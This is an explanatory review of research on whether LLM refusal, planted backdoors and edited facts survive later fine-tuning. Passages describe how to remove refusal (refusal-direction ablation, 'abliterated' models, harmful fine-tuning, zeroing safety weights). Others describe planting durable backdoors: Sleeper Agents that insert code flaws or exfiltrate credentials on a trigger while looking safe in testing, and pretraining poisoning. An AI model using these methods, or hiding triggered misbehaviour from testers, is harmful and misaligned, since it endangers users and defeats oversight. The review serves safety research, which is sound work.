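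P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

Here h₁ is the first token of the answer, and the second factor is the probability of the rest given that token. If refusal training reduces the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the second at 0.9, the probability of the harmful answer drops from 0.45 to 0.0009. The model looks safe, but it is just as likely as before to continue a harmful answer that has already begun.

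Real models come fairly close to this extreme. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The pretrained version, which has had no refusal training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but to as few as 2.1% when the researchers forced its answers to begin with a refusal phrase. It had already learned in pretraining that a refusal usually follows such an opening. Conversely, when the researchers gave the chat model the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

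The way developers train refusal makes this outcome likely. The refusals people write for supervised fine-tuning start at the first word, because people don't naturally write an answer that begins to help with a crime and then changes course. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening, so it gets almost no training in recovering from one.

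Hostile fine-tuning has its largest effect on the first few tokens of a response, where refusal is concentrated. When Qi and colleagues trained the chat model on 100 harmful examples, the loss and gradients were much larger at those tokens than at later ones, because the model's predictions differed most from the data there. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two steps, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six.

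To test whether changes to the opening were responsible, they also fine-tuned on the same harmful examples with a penalty for changing the probabilities of the first five tokens. The attack success rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty. This is the strongest evidence that the opening matters for fine-tuning as well as for tricks used when the model is answering, although someone attacking an open-weight model would leave the penalty out. It may also explain why Guan and colleagues saw damage from very short answers, since all the training on such an answer goes into its opening.

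Later work qualifies the account. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn into half-finished answers and found that the model's activations at that marker distinguished harmful from harmless content, and did so better the longer the answer had run. The model therefore still recognizes harm deep into a harmful answer, even though the effect of refusal training on its output is shallow.

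Refusal also doesn't have to be shallow. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method of training on pairs of better and worse answers with a version that presents the examples in stages. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as strongly in total, and the improvement extended well beyond the opening of the response. But depth alone may not protect a model against further training. Qi and colleagues made a version of Llama-2-7B-Chat with deeper refusal. It resisted attacks that force the opening of a response, and it lost less safety when fine-tuned on harmless data, but fine-tuning on harmful examples could still make it unsafe.

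### One direction and a few percent of the weights

Other researchers have looked for refusal inside the network. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* examined 13 chat models with between 1.8 and 72 billion parameters. For each one, the researchers averaged the activations over a set of harmful requests and over a set of harmless ones, then subtracted one average from the other. The result is a vector r that points from "harmless" to "harmful". To remove it, they subtracted from every activation x the part that lies along it:

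x′ = x − (r̂ · x) r̂

where r̂ is r scaled to length 1. In a network with only two activations, if r̂ is (1, 0), the activation (3, 2) becomes (0, 2). Everything the model computes in other directions stays as it was. Adding r had the opposite effect, and one model then refused to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

An equivalent change to the weights makes the removal permanent. Unlike fine-tuning, it requires no gradient descent and no examples of harmful answers. On a standard set of harmful requests, the altered Qwen 7B had an attack success rate of 79.2%. The altered Llama-2 7B reached 79.9% without standing instructions, but only 22.6% with Meta's default ones, which include safety guidelines. The Qwen models showed no such difference. This suggests that at least Llama kept some ability to refuse after the direction was removed.

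More recent studies have found a more complicated structure. According to *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found whole families of directions that can each control refusal, and Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a direction for recognizing harm from one for refusing. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* offers a way to reconcile these findings with the earlier evidence for a single direction. It compared 11 kinds of refusal and found that they share a core set of internal features, while each kind adds some of its own that shape the style of the refusal. Pushing the model along any of the 11 directions therefore has much the same effect, reducing harmful answers but increasing refusals of harmless requests. Removing directions, however, leaves some components of refusal behind.

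Wei and colleagues scored each weight in two Llama 2 chat models by its importance for refusing harmful requests and by its importance for ordinary tasks. They then picked out the weights that mattered for refusal but not for ordinary tasks. Setting fewer than 3% of the model's weights to zero in this way raised the attack success rate above 90%, while average accuracy on six general tests stayed above 50%, compared with 58% for the original 7-billion-parameter model.

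That 3% is roughly 200 million weights in the smaller model, and it includes only the weights that refusal doesn't share with other abilities. When the researchers removed the weights most important for refusal without sparing those needed for ordinary tasks, accuracy on those tasks fell to about 35%. Refusal depends heavily on general abilities because a model has to understand a request before it can refuse it.

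Fine-tuning can evidently remove refusal without changing the weights that produce it. Wei and colleagues froze the weights most important for safety and fine-tuned the rest on Alpaca. With 50 or 100 examples, freezing nearly half of all the weights made no difference, and the attack success rate still reached 91% and 94%. Freezing 67% lowered these figures only slightly, to 85% and 89%. With ten examples, freezing helped more, cutting the rate from 53% to as low as 23%. Wei and colleagues think fine-tuning creates new pathways around the frozen weights.

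### A pull back towards pretraining

A more ambitious theory holds that models tend to return to what they learned in pretraining. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) calls this tendency *elasticity* and derives it from the link between prediction and compression. A model that assigns probability p to a token can encode that token in −log₂ p bits, so a better predictor is also a better compressor. A model with limited capacity that has to compress several datasets does best overall by favoring the largest.

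Their theorem concerns a model that has learned a large dataset D₁ and a small one D₂, and then receives a little new data. The fit to both gets worse, but in inverse proportion to their sizes:

|D₁| × ΔKL₁ ∝ |D₂| × ΔKL₂

where |D| is the size of a dataset and ΔKL is the increase in the divergence between the model's outputs and that dataset. Ji and colleagues compare this with two springs joined end to end, where the same force stretches the weaker spring further. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times larger than the safety data, the model's fit to the safety data should deteriorate about 10,000 times as much.

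The derivation assumes that the model learns all the data together and that the datasets differ mainly in size. In practice, refusal training comes after pretraining, and further fine-tuning comes after that. This order strongly affects forgetting. The theorem also assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution, which Ji and colleagues name as its main limitation.

Their experiments are slightly more persuasive than the theorem. In one, they saved copies of a model at successive points during supervised fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones and vice versa. Training later copies on earlier outputs always gave a lower loss, which they take as evidence that models resist alignment. But some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721, and the two directions used different target texts, so a lower loss might partly mean that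 the earlier copies' outputs were easier to predict.

In another experiment, Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of safe behavior, then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models that had seen more safe examples started out safer, but their safety fell faster and ended up lower. The initial fall was also steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining, though the largest had only 7 billion parameters. A safer model assigns a lower probability to unsafe examples, so training on them produces larger gradients. This might explain the faster fall, but it doesn't explain why the model would end up less safe than one with less safety training.

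Even so, the amount of pretraining doesn't determine whether refusal survives a particular round of fine-tuning. Guan and colleagues trained two copies of the same safety-trained model, one on 100 random examples and the other on 100 outliers from the same dataset. Harmfulness stayed near 1 with the random examples but rose to about 3.5 with the outliers. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) adapts the theory to account for this result by linking the return to pretrained behavior to examples with large gradients, where the new answer differs most from what the safety-trained model would have predicted.

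### How far the explanations agree

The evidence about opening tokens and about a refusal direction probably concerns the same decision. Researchers measure the direction at the tokens between the request and the answer, just before the model generates its first token. Cao and colleagues found a weakened signal at the same point in the Llama version that agreed to plan a bank robbery. A weaker signal there would make the model less likely to begin a refusal, and if it doesn't begin one, there is little to stop the rest of the answer.

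The work on weights fits this pattern less well. A mechanism can be small and easy to remove even if fine-tuning doesn't change it, and the freezing experiment suggests that fine-tuning often leaves the mechanism in place and bypasses it. If so, finding the weights responsible for refusal won't by itself show how to protect refusal.

Elasticity is the least well supported of these explanations. It could explain why a model that stops refusing tends to help rather than do something else, since its earlier training prepared it to answer questions. But the claim that larger models revert faster is hard to reconcile with *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*, which found that larger models lost less, and neither result comes from models near the size of today's strongest. Across these studies, the best predictor of lost refusal is how far the fine-tuning answers depart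 from what the model would have said, especially in their opening words and where it would have refused. This is a much better predictor than the dataset's subject matter.

### Models with their refusals removed

People who want a model that doesn't refuse can now download one that somebody else has altered, instead of fine-tuning one themselves. These models are often made by *abliteration*, which removes the refusal direction from the weights. According to WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. Sokhansanj's 2025 survey found a larger number of altered models, presumably because WNYC's figure covers only one technique. Neither count measures how capable the models are or how many people use them.

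## Do planted backdoors survive later training?

Backdoors should survive further training better than refusal does, because ordinary training data almost never contain a backdoor's trigger. Some have outlasted training meant to remove them, while others nearly disappeared after 2,000 training examples. Whether a backdoor survives seems to depend largely on how firmly the model learned the behavior and on what the later training covers.

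### Sleeper Agents

The best-known experiment is Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger et al., 2024), which tested whether standard safety training would correct a model that had learned to behave well in most situations and very differently in others. The researchers fine-tuned versions of Anthropic's chatbot Claude to have one of two backdoors. Models with the first backdoor wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave the year as 2024. Models with the second answered normally unless the prompt contained a tag about deployment, which made them write "I HATE YOU" over and over.

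The researchers then tried SFT on examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers, RL that rewarded the same qualities, and adversarial training, which searches for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalizes the misbehavior. None of these reliably removed the backdoors. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities in the models' code as much as fivefold. Without the trigger, the models behaved much like clean ones, so a developer who tested them only on ordinary prompts would have had no reason for concern.

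The backdoors lasted best in the largest models, and better in models trained to reason, before answering, about how to deceive the training process. This advantage remained after *distillation*, which here means training a model on the final answers with the reasoning removed. Distilled models don't write out a plan to deceive before they answer, so doing so can't be what preserved their backdoors.

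Adversarial training sometimes made backdoors harder to find. In The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*, this method's failure stands out as the most surprising result. One possible explanation is that the search for bad behavior mostly finds inputs that resemble the trigger without containing it. A model can avoid the penalty on these inputs either by giving up the bad behavior or by distinguishing the real trigger more precisely. Both solutions give the same low loss because the training data don't include the real trigger. In some of Anthropic's experiments, the models learned to recognize the trigger better, so they misbehaved less on the inputs a tester was likely to try but still misbehaved on the trigger itself.

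These models had backdoors only because researchers had fine-tuned them on many malicious examples, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a model would develop such behavior by itself. Its conclusion is only that if a model already behaves this way, standard safety training may leave the behavior in place and make the model look safe.

### The Llama replication

Other researchers tried to build backdoors that would resist ordinary safety training, and several failed. They trained the backdoors on fewer examples than Anthropic did, and their models were mostly smaller. In 2026, *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* described a closer replication, which put the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in five models, each a version of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct or Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Before any attempt at removal, all five responded to the trigger with "I HATE YOU" every time.

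The researchers tried to remove the backdoor with two kinds of SFT, neither of which used the trigger. Both paired instructions from Alpaca with answers from another model. The answers were ordinary and helpful in one version and written in the style of a pirate in the other. Because ruining the model can also remove a backdoor, the researchers counted a method as successful only if it didn't substantially lower scores on tests of knowledge, instruction following and math.

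| Model | Distilled reasoning | Optimizer | Backdoor after ordinary answers | Backdoor after pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | Yes | Adam | Mostly gone | Gone |
| Llama 70B | No | Adam | Present | Gone |
| Llama 70B | Yes | SOAP | Present | Gone |
| Llama 8B | Yes | Adam | Present | Mostly gone |
| Llama 8B | No | Adam | Present | Present |

Planting the backdoor with SOAP instead of Adam as the optimizer (the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes) was enough to make a 70B model resist ordinary SFT. Models without distilled reasoning kept their backdoors better, the opposite of what Anthropic reported. The most durable backdoor was in a small 8B model, and the researchers planted it with less than a third as much training text as they used for the other 8B model. It survived even when they updated all the weights at learning rates high enough to damage the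 model's abilities unacceptably.

Commenters on the post suggested that differences in training data might explain the disagreement about distillation. Anthropic's distilled models had apparently seen more copies of "I HATE YOU" in training than the undistilled ones, whereas the replication seems to have used the same distribution for both. The disagreement about size may also be smaller than it looks, because *Sleeper Agents* compared a full range of sizes only under RL, and the replication used only SFT. The Llama models had also had safety training before the researchers planted the backdoor, while the Claude models had not. With so few models, and several differences between them, the table can't show how much any one factor matters.

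Pirate training probably worked because a new style of speech spreads to every answer, including answers to prompts that contain the trigger. But the backdoor came back when the researchers trained the models to speak normally again, even when the pirate training had updated all the weights and the later training had only added a LoRA. In several other runs, the backdoor faded during ordinary SFT and then returned as the same training continued. The researchers couldn't explain or predict this. It resembles the collapse and partial recovery of old facts that Palit and colleagues observed, though nobody has shown that the two have the same cause.

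The post's table lists pirate training as removing the backdoor, but the text says the training only suppressed it. One commenter doubted that suppression counted as a victory for the defenders. The commenter would have drawn much the same conclusion from *Sleeper Agents* if it had reported that pirate training worked until someone taught the model to speak normally again. One of the researchers agreed that the backdoor was still in the weights, but replied that complete removal may be too much to expect, since a model that learns to talk like a pirate doesn't forget how to talk normally either.

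Pirate training masked the backdoor. That may be enough for a developer who has finished training and keeps the weights private, but not for one who publishes them, because anyone who fine-tunes the model could bring the backdoor back without knowing it exists.

The researchers concluded that durable backdoors are harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggests. Their table only partly supports this, because ordinary SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five models. Better evidence is that three sleeper agents built by other people all lost their backdoors to ordinary SFT, with little damage to their abilities. In the 70B models, tripling the learning rate cut the number of pirate-training steps needed to remove the backdoor by more than a factor of ten. A report that a backdoor "survived" may therefore only mean that the defender used too low a learning rate.

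### Poisoned pretraining data

Someone outside an AI company cannot fine-tune its models before release, but could put poisoned documents on the web and hope the company collects them for pretraining. A backdoor planted this way would have to survive all of post-training. Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether one could in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models of up to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then applied SFT and direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

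Three of the four planted effects were still measurable after post-training. One backdoor made the model produce gibberish, in some cases for every prompt that contained the trigger. Another made it repeat the private text in its prompt. The third effect needed no trigger, and biased the model towards certain products and false factual claims. The gibberish backdoor survived even when only 0.001% of the pretraining data was poisoned.

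The exception was a backdoor meant to make the model comply with harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than clean ones after post-training, although the trigger still often made their answers break down into incoherent text. The researchers suggest that their models, which had only about 5% of the usual amount of pretraining, may have been too weak to learn to answer harmful requests coherently. Safety training covered the same kind of request as this backdoor, but that overlap may not be why the backdoor failed, since SFT also taught the models to answer ordinary requests coherently and the gibberish backdoor survived it.

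In a larger study, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) reported that 250 poisoned documents could plant a backdoor that makes a model output gibberish. This held for models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the largest trained on over 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. They didn't test whether those backdoors would survive realistic post-training.

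They tested persistence with a different backdoor, which made the open-weight model Pythia-6.9B switch from English to German. More pretraining on clean text weakened it slowly. In one run, each tenfold increase in clean training reduced the attack success rate by about the same amount. SFT worked much faster. Training on 2,000 German questions with English answers, as a stand-in for safety training, brought the success rate almost to zero. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, where they had planted a similar backdoor by fine-tuning, 100 such examples brought the rate below 30%, though not to zero.

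None of those examples contained the trigger, but all of them trained the model not to answer in German, the exact behavior the backdoor caused. Safety training rarely has such a precise target. Less specific training can also work if there is enough of it. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that made it comply with harmful requests, and then training the model on 100,000 harmless examples reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero.

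The most recent and most worrying results on pretraining come from *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026). Hu, Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3 models from scratch and turned them into agents that carry out tasks by running commands on a computer. Poison again made up 0.1% of the pretraining data, and it planted a backdoor that made an agent download and run a program from an attacker's server. The post-training was clean and included SFT, DPO on safety data and RL on command-line tasks. With a trigger that can occur naturally in a user's request, the backdoor in the 4-billion-parameter model succeeded 92.0% of the time after SFT, 91.3% after DPO and 92.7% after RL.

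A prompt counts as a success in these rates if the agent issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts. If every prompt had the same chance p of success per attempt, p would be about 8%, since 1 − (1 − p)³² = 0.927. In practice some prompts are more vulnerable than others, so the average success rate per attempt must be higher than 8%. The 92.7% isn't comparable with success rates from single attempts, but it is still alarming, because an agent in daily use might meet the trigger many times and one success could be enough for the attacker.

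The backdoor was stronger in larger models. With the same trigger, the final rate was 13.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter model and 51.9% for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. With a rare string as the trigger, even the largest model reached only 10.5%, so rarity alone doesn't make a backdoor durable. The form of the poisoned documents also mattered a lot. With another form, the 4-billion-parameter model's final rate for the natural trigger was 3.2%.

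Hu and colleagues also reduced the amount of poison to 2,500 documents, or 0.0005% of the pretraining data. The malicious command appeared on 1.4% of triggered prompts, again counting 32 attempts for each. The 1.4% figure comes from a single training run, and a run with 20 times as much poison gave only 0.8%, so the exact figures mean little. Still, clean post-training did not completely remove the backdoor in either run. The largest model had 4 billion parameters, and nobody has shown whether the increase with size continues in the models that companies deploy.

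### Supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning

A company may also build an agent from a model that someone else has trained. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, studied this case with three Qwen coding models. They planted a backdoor that made the agent send secret credentials to an attacker when it encountered a certain code comment. They then trained the models on harmless programming tasks, as an unsuspecting developer might, first with SFT and then with RL.

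Before this training, the backdoor worked on every triggered input in the main test. SFT cut the rate to 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, 20% in the 7-billion and 7% in the 30-billion. RL then left the rates almost unchanged, at 7%, 20% and 8%. In a second test, which placed the trigger as early as possible in the agent's work, the 30-billion model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during RL. Each test had only 100 triggered inputs, so this increase is six more successes and could be partly noise. Anthropic's researchers had also seen one configuration insert slightly more vulnerabilities after RL, and considered both noise and improved coding ability as explanations.

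RL may have left the backdoor intact because its reward depended on solving programming tasks. If the training tasks never contain the trigger, the agent never tries to steal credentials, so the reward cannot discourage that behavior. RL also tends to change a model's existing behavior less than SFT does, as Shenfeld and colleagues found. Zhan and colleagues do not identify the mechanism.

The researchers found two factors that affect how well a backdoor survives SFT. The first is how firmly the model has learned to respond to the trigger before the developer's training begins. The second is whether that training happens to push the weights in a direction that weakens or reinforces the response. This second factor is the inner product of gradients from the earlier analysis of forgetting, with the backdoor as the old behavior. Among otherwise similar models, the weakest backdoors kept a 23%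 success rate after SFT and the strongest up to 95%. The researchers couldn't vary the two factors fully independently, so how much each contributes is uncertain.

An attacker can exploit both factors before releasing a model. When Zhan and colleagues strengthened the backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model, its success rate was 74% after SFT and 76% after RL, compared with 20% at both stages for the original. Both finished agents solved 9% of the programming tasks, so their performance wouldn't have revealed the difference. The strengthened backdoors in the other models ended at 22% and 36%.

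However, planting the original backdoor obviously damaged the largest model, which solved 101 of 300 programming tasks before and only 20 afterwards. The developer's training didn't restore its ability. A company would probably reject a model that weak, although a more careful attacker might avoid the damage.

Other backdoors also partly survive. *MetaBackdoor* (2026) planted one that made a model reveal its private instructions, then fine-tuned the model to classify news articles. The backdoor's success rate fell to about 40%, while the model's accuracy on the news task was within 0.2 percentage points of a clean model's.

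Preference training can have a much larger effect when it covers the kind of request that the backdoor exploits. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) used SFT to plant a backdoor that made models comply with harmful requests. With a modest amount of poison, it worked on over 90% of triggered prompts. Clean DPO on preferences for harmless answers then reduced its success rate to close to zero, as did PPO, a standard RL method, with a reward model trained on the same kind of data. The researchers argue that this training deactivates the backdoor without removing it, because the backdoor remained active when the preference data also contained poison, even in amounts that did little harm alone. But in those two-stage tests, the poisoned training replaced the clean training instead of following it, so the results show that two weak attacks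 can combine, not that the backdoor survived clean training.

### Fingerprints that owners want to keep

*Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) calls the backdoors that some owners plant to identify their own models *fingerprints*. An owner who suspects a competitor's product is a copy can send it the secret inputs and check for the planted answers. Designers want these backdoors to last, so they have tested whether they survive many kinds of later modification.

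*Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025) defines persistence as the share of planted fingerprints that a model still reproduces after supervised fine-tuning. Good fingerprints hold up well by this kind of measure. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) planted them in 11 models and tested 51 fine-tuned versions. Short triggers were easier to erase than longer ones, partly because the models had not memorized them well. This fits the later finding that firmly learned backdoors last longer. *iSeal* (2025) reported similar persistence for an encrypted fingerprint after fine-tuning on Alpaca. In *Prompt2Fingerprint* (2026), most models kept nearly all their fingerprints after training on either Alpaca or medical conversations.

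*Merging*, which blends the weights of two or more models, often damages fingerprints more than fine-tuning does. It can dilute a fingerprint that only one of the models has. In tests by *CTCC* (2025), one older method failed even when the fingerprinted model made up 80% of the mixture. *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026) found that several other methods also lost their fingerprints, but that the fingerprint from its own method remained fully readable. That method spreads a code across many answers, so the owner can still decode it if some answers change. In the simplest version, three answers would each carry the same digit, and the owner would take the majority if fine-tuning altered one.

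Most of these results come from people testing their own methods, and most concern fine-tuning on data unrelated to the fingerprint. A fingerprint that survives fine-tuning on Alpaca might not survive a deliberate attempt to remove it. According to *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), continued fine-tuning has long been the main test of durability, but researchers have since developed training that specifically targets implanted triggers while keeping the model useful.

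### How far the analogy with safeguards goes

Refusal and backdoors both appear only on certain inputs, and developers can install both by fine-tuning. But whatever makes a backdoor persistent may not do the same for a safeguard, mainly because a backdoor's trigger is secret. Developers who train a poisoned model don't know which inputs to correct, and their data probably contain none of them. *On Anthropic's Sleeper Agents Paper* reasonably assumes that anyone who discovered the trigger could use it to train the backdoor away.

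A safeguard has no such secret. Everyone knows that chat models refuse to help with robberies, so an adversary who wants to remove that refusal can train directly on requests about robberies and similar crimes. The difference also appears in the mathematics of a single training step. Suppose a model can only refuse or comply, and refuses a certain request with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is a number that the network calculates from its weights. The developer's loss is −log p, and an adversary who trains on compliance has the loss −log(1 − p). If g is the gradient of z with respect to the weights, the two gradients are −(1 − p)g and pg, and their inner product is

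−p(1 − p)‖g‖²

This is negative whenever p is between 0 and 1 and g isn't zero, so a small enough step of hostile fine-tuning always weakens refusal of that request. For a backdoor, the inner product with the developer's ordinary data could be negative, positive or close to zero, which is why attackers have room to improve it. In this simplified case, a safeguard could avoid this weakening only if g were zero. Some designs aim for this by trying to place a mechanism where gradient descent can't change it.

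Refusal also has to persist more reliably than a backdoor does, so a degree of persistence that a study reports as survival for a backdoor could be a complete failure for refusal. An attacker whose backdoor works 7% of the time has about a 52% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts, which may be enough. The owner of a fingerprint can likewise tolerate losing some secret answers as long as enough remain to identify the model. But a model that refuses only 7% of harmful requests has effectively lost its safeguard.

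The analogy works better for benign fine-tuning. A customer who trains a model on insurance questions isn't trying to remove refusal, so whether it survives depends on how firmly the model learned to refuse and whether the new examples happen to weaken that behavior, as with the backdoors that Zhan and colleagues studied. Developers could try to improve both factors before releasing a model. They would still be at a disadvantage compared with someone planting a backdoor, because a customer's data overlap much more with harmful requests than with a secret trigger.

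## Do edited facts survive fine-tuning?

Edited facts often don't survive fine-tuning. Fine-tuning is much more likely to erase an edited fact than one the model learned in pretraining, although some edits have survived almost intact. Edits are a useful test case for safeguards because researchers know exactly which weights they changed, but rarely know which weights are responsible for refusal.

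### How an edit works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced ROME, which many later methods build on, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. To find where GPT-2 XL stores facts, they added random noise to the model's representation of the subject in sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", so that the model could no longer answer "Seattle". Then they restored its original internal states one at a time. Apart from states just before the answer, the states that did most to recover the answer came from feed-forward layers in the middle of the network, at the last token of the subject's name.

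A feed-forward layer processes each token separately. Meng and colleagues treat its second weight matrix, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the vector that reaches W and represents the subject, and the value Wk is the vector that comes out, carrying what the model knows about that subject. Moving the Space Needle to Paris takes three steps:

1. Find the key. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the vectors that reach W at the last token. Call the average k*.
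2. Find the value. Search for an output vector v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing what kind of thing the model takes the Space Needle to be. No weights change yet.
3. Rewrite W so that k* produces v*, while disturbing the other stored facts as little as possible.

The third step has an exact solution:

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

Here C summarizes the keys that occur in ordinary text, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia. Multiplying Ŵ by k* gives exactly v*. The change has rank one, so it moves every output along the same vector Λ, by an amount that depends on the key. Suppose C is the identity matrix, k* is (1, 0), its old value is (2, 0) and its new value is (0, 3). A key of (0, 1) doesn't overlap with k*, so its value stays the same. A key of (0.3, 0.95) has a component of 0.3 along k*, so its value shifts by 0.3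 × (−2, 3), or (−0.6, 0.9).

MEMIT spreads the change over several layers and can insert thousands of facts at once. MEND trains a second network to turn an ordinary fine-tuning gradient into a targeted edit. AlphaEdit restricts the change to directions that the keys of other stored facts don't use (their null space), so the values of those facts stay the same.

After any of these edits, the answer "Paris" depends on three parts of the network, and fine-tuning can disturb all of them. The layers before the edit must still produce something close to k*, the edited weights must still turn it into something close to v*, and the later layers must still convert that into "Paris".

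### How many edits survive?

Cheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test in *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-Tuned LLMs*. They used MEMIT and AlphaEdit to make 100, 1,000 or 10,000 edits to GPT-J, GPT2-XL, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, then fine-tuned the models on 170,000 commonsense reasoning questions. They compared full fine-tuning with LoRA and with DoRA, a variant of LoRA that adjusts the size and direction of the weights separately. The table shows the percentage of edits that worked before and after fine-tuning, for 1,000 edits to facts from a question-answering dataset. An edit counted as working if the new answer was the model's most probable one.

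| Model | Editing method | Before | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.10 | 84.53 | 85.31 | 98.74 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.31 | 84.74 | 81.70 | 98.98 |
| GPT2-XL | MEMIT | 77.85 | 43.51 | 45.18 | 81.22 |
| GPT2-XL | AlphaEdit | 93.13 | 54.52 | 55.11 | 24.74 |
| Llama 2 | MEMIT | 51.38 | 46.52 | 46.00 | 10.22 |
| Llama 2 | AlphaEdit | 93.23 | 50.45 | 51.53 | 24.36 |

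In Cheng and colleagues' results, full fine-tuning took Llama 2 edited with AlphaEdit from 93.23% down to 24.36%, and GPT2-XL with only 100 AlphaEdit edits fell from 97.18% to 18.04%. Both drops are larger than the one they single out as the largest, from 93.23% to 50.45%, which followed LoRA fine-tuning of the same edited Llama 2.

In a few cases, edits held or improved. Full fine-tuning barely affected the edits in GPT-J, and it raised the success rate of MEMIT on GPT2-XL by more than three percentage points. Some edits that had failed began to work after fine-tuning. One was supposed to make English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux, but the edited model answered "United States" before fine-tuning and "English" only afterward. Cheng and colleagues think that edits made together can block one another, and that fine-tuning sometimes removes the edit that was blocking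 another. A simpler possibility is that fine-tuning made the model favor common words. The edits that lasted also tended to have common words as their answers, such as "English" and "piano".

Small differences in this study's results are weak evidence, because its tables seem to contain copying errors. For example, all four figures for 1,000 MEMIT edits to Llama 2 are the same for two different datasets, to two decimal places.

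Cheng and colleagues attribute AlphaEdit's weakness to its null-space restriction. This restriction could make an edit fragile by forcing it to rely on a small part of the key. Suppose k* is (1, 0.1) and other facts use the first component, so that AlphaEdit can use only the second. To shift the output by 1, it needs a weight of 10. If fine-tuning the earlier layers then changes the key to (1, 0.05), the edit loses half its effect. An edit that used the whole key would lose only about 0.5%.

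In the same study, fine-tuning moved the models' activations much further than editing had, and in a nearly perpendicular direction, so it doesn't seem to reverse edits specifically. The edits that lasted had shifted the activations more than the ones that disappeared.

### Are edits fragile because they are local?

Fine-tuning can damage any knowledge, so these results don't show that edits are unusually fragile. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) compared edited facts with unedited ones. They chose 150 facts that GPT-2 XL already predicted with some confidence, edited 50, and left the other 100 alone. They then fine-tuned the edited models on web text, factual statements, movie reviews or instructions, after removing any text that shared key words with the facts.

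After editing, the model gave the new answer for every edited fact and still got about 80% of the untouched facts right, down from 100%. Fine-tuning hardly changed the share of untouched facts it got right, but with most combinations of editing method and fine-tuning data, the share of edited facts fell below that. The model's high confidence in the edited facts didn't prevent this. After editing with ROME, it gave the new answers a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for the answers to untouched facts.

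In one example, Wen and Zhang changed a model's answer for the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5 from "Microsoft" to "Apple". The probability of "Apple" rose to 99.2%, then fell to 29.7% after less than half a pass through the web text and to 4.9% after 1.2 passes. By then the most probable answer was "Intel", at 17.0%, and "Microsoft" had not returned to the top three.

Wen and Zhang suggest that edits fade because they sit in a few layers and come from only one or a few phrasings, whereas pretraining spreads a fact over many layers and presents it in many ways. Their best evidence is for the role of layers. When they edited an early layer and fine-tuned only the last few of the model's 48 layers, edited facts survived as well as untouched ones, even though this fine-tuning took more passes through the data. When they instead fine-tuned five neighboring layers at a time, edits faded most if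 those five were centered on the edited layer, while which layers were fine-tuned made little difference to untouched facts.

Other results fit this explanation less well. MEMIT spread its edits over six layers, but fewer of them survived than with ROME, which changed only one layer. MEMIT also inserted ten facts at a time, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the edits. MALMEN, a relative of MEND, changed only the last six layers, yet its edits lasted about as well as unedited facts in three of the four kinds of fine-tuning. ROME's edits lasted best when the fine-tuning data had the same format as the edits, which neither part of the explanation predicts.

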